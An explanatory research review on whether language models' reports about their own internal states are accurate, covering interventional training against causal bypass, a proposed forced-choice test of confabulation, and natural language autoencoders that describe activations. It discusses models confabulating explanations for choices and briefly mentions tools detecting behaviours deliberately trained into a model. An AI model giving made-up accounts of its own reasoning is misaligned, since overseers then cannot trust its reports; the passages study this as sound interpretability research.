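A model can learn to report an internal state correctly by inferring it from other clues, without using the state itself. Its reports will then be wrong when the state doesn't match those clues. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested for this by training models to report a single internal value, such as the activation of one neuron. With ordinary training, the reports closely matched the natural values. The researchers then overwrote the value and asked again. For neurons in the later layers and at earlier positions in the text, the reports were no better than chance, so the models had been inferring those values from other clues.

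Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training. The models became much better at reporting them, without losing accuracy on natural values. They also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where the usual clues were less reliable. The skill carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a trained self-explainer on forced outputs. But the researchers forced an internal value rather than an answer, and the model only had to report that value, not explain a choice. Nguyen and colleagues did train models on forced answers, but only to say whether they had meant to give them.

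An experimenter could combine these designs by training a model on Macbeth's preferences and on correct reports, then using a logit bias to make it choose the flat Macbeth would reject. The experimenter would then ask how heavily the model had weighed each feature. An accurate model would report the same weights as before, even though they favoured the other flat. If it instead reported weights that suited the forced choice, it would be confabulating, and the difference from the earlier weights would measure how much.

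### Turning activations into words

Researchers can use a separate system to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one copy of the model writes the description and another rebuilds the activation from it. The rebuilt activations capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Two colleagues who both call a blue house "the red one" can still direct each other to it. The two copies are trained together, so they could likewise come to share a misleading description. Fluent descriptions aren't evidence of accuracy either, because the developers first train the system on summaries written by Claude and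 then penalise it for straying from that style.

Anthropic's researchers checked some descriptions by intervening. In one case, the description of an activation suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed this word to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's answers changed. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the model's choice, but say that it could equally have represented the instructions or an inclination towards a particular answer.

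Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help explain behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and had it predict whether a particular edit would change what the model did. Neither natural language autoencoders nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour. But where the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

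This result supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predictor change the activations and observe the effect, which Anthropic's researchers had done with the rhyme.

If an experimenter forced an answer by steering, such a description might include the concept that the steering vector added. If the experimenter used a logit bias instead, even a perfect description could show only that the model had favoured A.
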